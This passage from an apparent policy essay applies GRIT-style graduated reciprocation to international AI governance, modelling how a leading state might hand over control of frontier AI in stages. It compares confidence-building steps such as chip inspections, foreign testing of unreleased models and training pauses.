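The leader will not give up 100 at once to gain 80. But it could hand over a tenth of its control in each of ten periods, on the understanding that its partners will stop cooperating for good if it misses a step. The later steps count for less, so the present cost is:

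10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 65

The leader now gains 15 by completing the handover. It never does better by stopping partway, because by then fewer steps remain and cooperation is still worth 80. Small changes to the plan can make it fail, however.

| Plan | Present cost to the leader | Present value of cooperation | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 100 | 100 | 80 | Refuses |
| Five steps of 20 | 82 | 80 | Refuses |
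| Ten steps of 10 | 65 | 80 | Takes all ten |
| Ten steps of 10, with cooperation ending at the tenth | 65 | 52 | Never starts |
| Ten steps, starting at 10 and growing 20% a period | 145 | 80 | Never starts |

Cooperation might end with the tenth step because the partners would then have everything they wanted. In that case the leader would refuse to take that step, since it would lose 10 and gain only 8. Everyone can foresee this, so the ninth step becomes the last possible one, and the leader would refuse it for the same reason. The same reasoning rules out every earlier step.

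One solution is to use smaller steps. With thirteen steps of about 7.7, the leader would lose less from each than the 8 it gains, so it would take even the last. The partners could also give the leader reason to expect continued cooperation afterwards. With ten steps, the leader would start if it saw at least a 47% chance that the partners would keep cooperating indefinitely. Regular new exchanges would help, for instance if each year's model needed fresh money and chips from the partners. In an open-ended process like GRIT, at least nobody announces in advance which step will be the last.

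Rising costs are harder to deal with. If each step costs 20% more than the one before, the tenth costs 52 and the present cost of all ten is 145. The leader would start only if the cost per step grew by no more than about 5% a period. Taking the same ten steps faster would not persuade the leader to start, because even an immediate handover costs 100.

### First steps for an AI project

No published proposal appears to apply GRIT to AI. The nearest proposals are more general. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* suggests steps each country could take to reassure the other, but does not focus on AI. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Both measures would require little sacrifice, but a leader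 planning to renege could take them as easily as a sincere one.

The best opening steps would cost a sincere leader little and a dishonest one a great deal.

| Step | Cost to a sincere leader | Cost to a leader planning to renege | Could the leader undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests | Low | Low | No, but it would rarely want to |
| Let inspectors count the chips in all large data centres | Some secrecy | High, because a secret project becomes harder to hide | It could expel them, but they would remember what they saw |
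| Let foreign staff test unreleased models | Some secrecy | High, if it meant to keep its best models to itself | Same as for inspectors |
| Pause a large training run for three months | Part of its lead | Less, if it can train secretly elsewhere | It could resume, but not recover the time |
| Release last year's weights | Low | Low | No |
| Give partners a current model and the chips to run it | High | Higher, because it loses the sole control it wanted | No, once they can use both without its help |

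Inspections and tests of unreleased models are the best first steps. Releasing old weights would do little to persuade partners, even though it looks generous because it is irreversible. Anyone can already download models only a few months behind the best. A pause would be more persuasive if inspectors could confirm that the chips were idle.

Even the most informative of these steps is evidence only about the leader who takes it, so partners would still need the irreversible transfer in the last row to happen early.

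Fast AI progress leaves less time for intermediate steps. NATO took about five months to make its first substantial response to Gorbachev's speech, and thirteen rounds at that pace would take more than five years. Kennedy, Khrushchev, Bush and Gorbachev showed that leaders can act within days, but partners would need longer to inspect or build a data centre. The Center for American Progress report points out that AI is increasingly able to help build its successors. The value of sole control could therefore rise sharply between rounds.

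Rapid growth can even make one large step easier than many small ones. Suppose the partners offered cooperation worth 11 a period instead of 8, or 110 in all. The leader would then accept a single handover, in which it would lose 100, or three growing steps, in which it would lose 108. It would refuse four growing steps, with losses of 113, or ten, with losses of 145. A leading state that expected AI to advance this quickly might therefore do best to spend a few months on inspections and then transfer control in two or three large steps. It would also want some assurance that its partners would keep cooperating once they had what they wanted.
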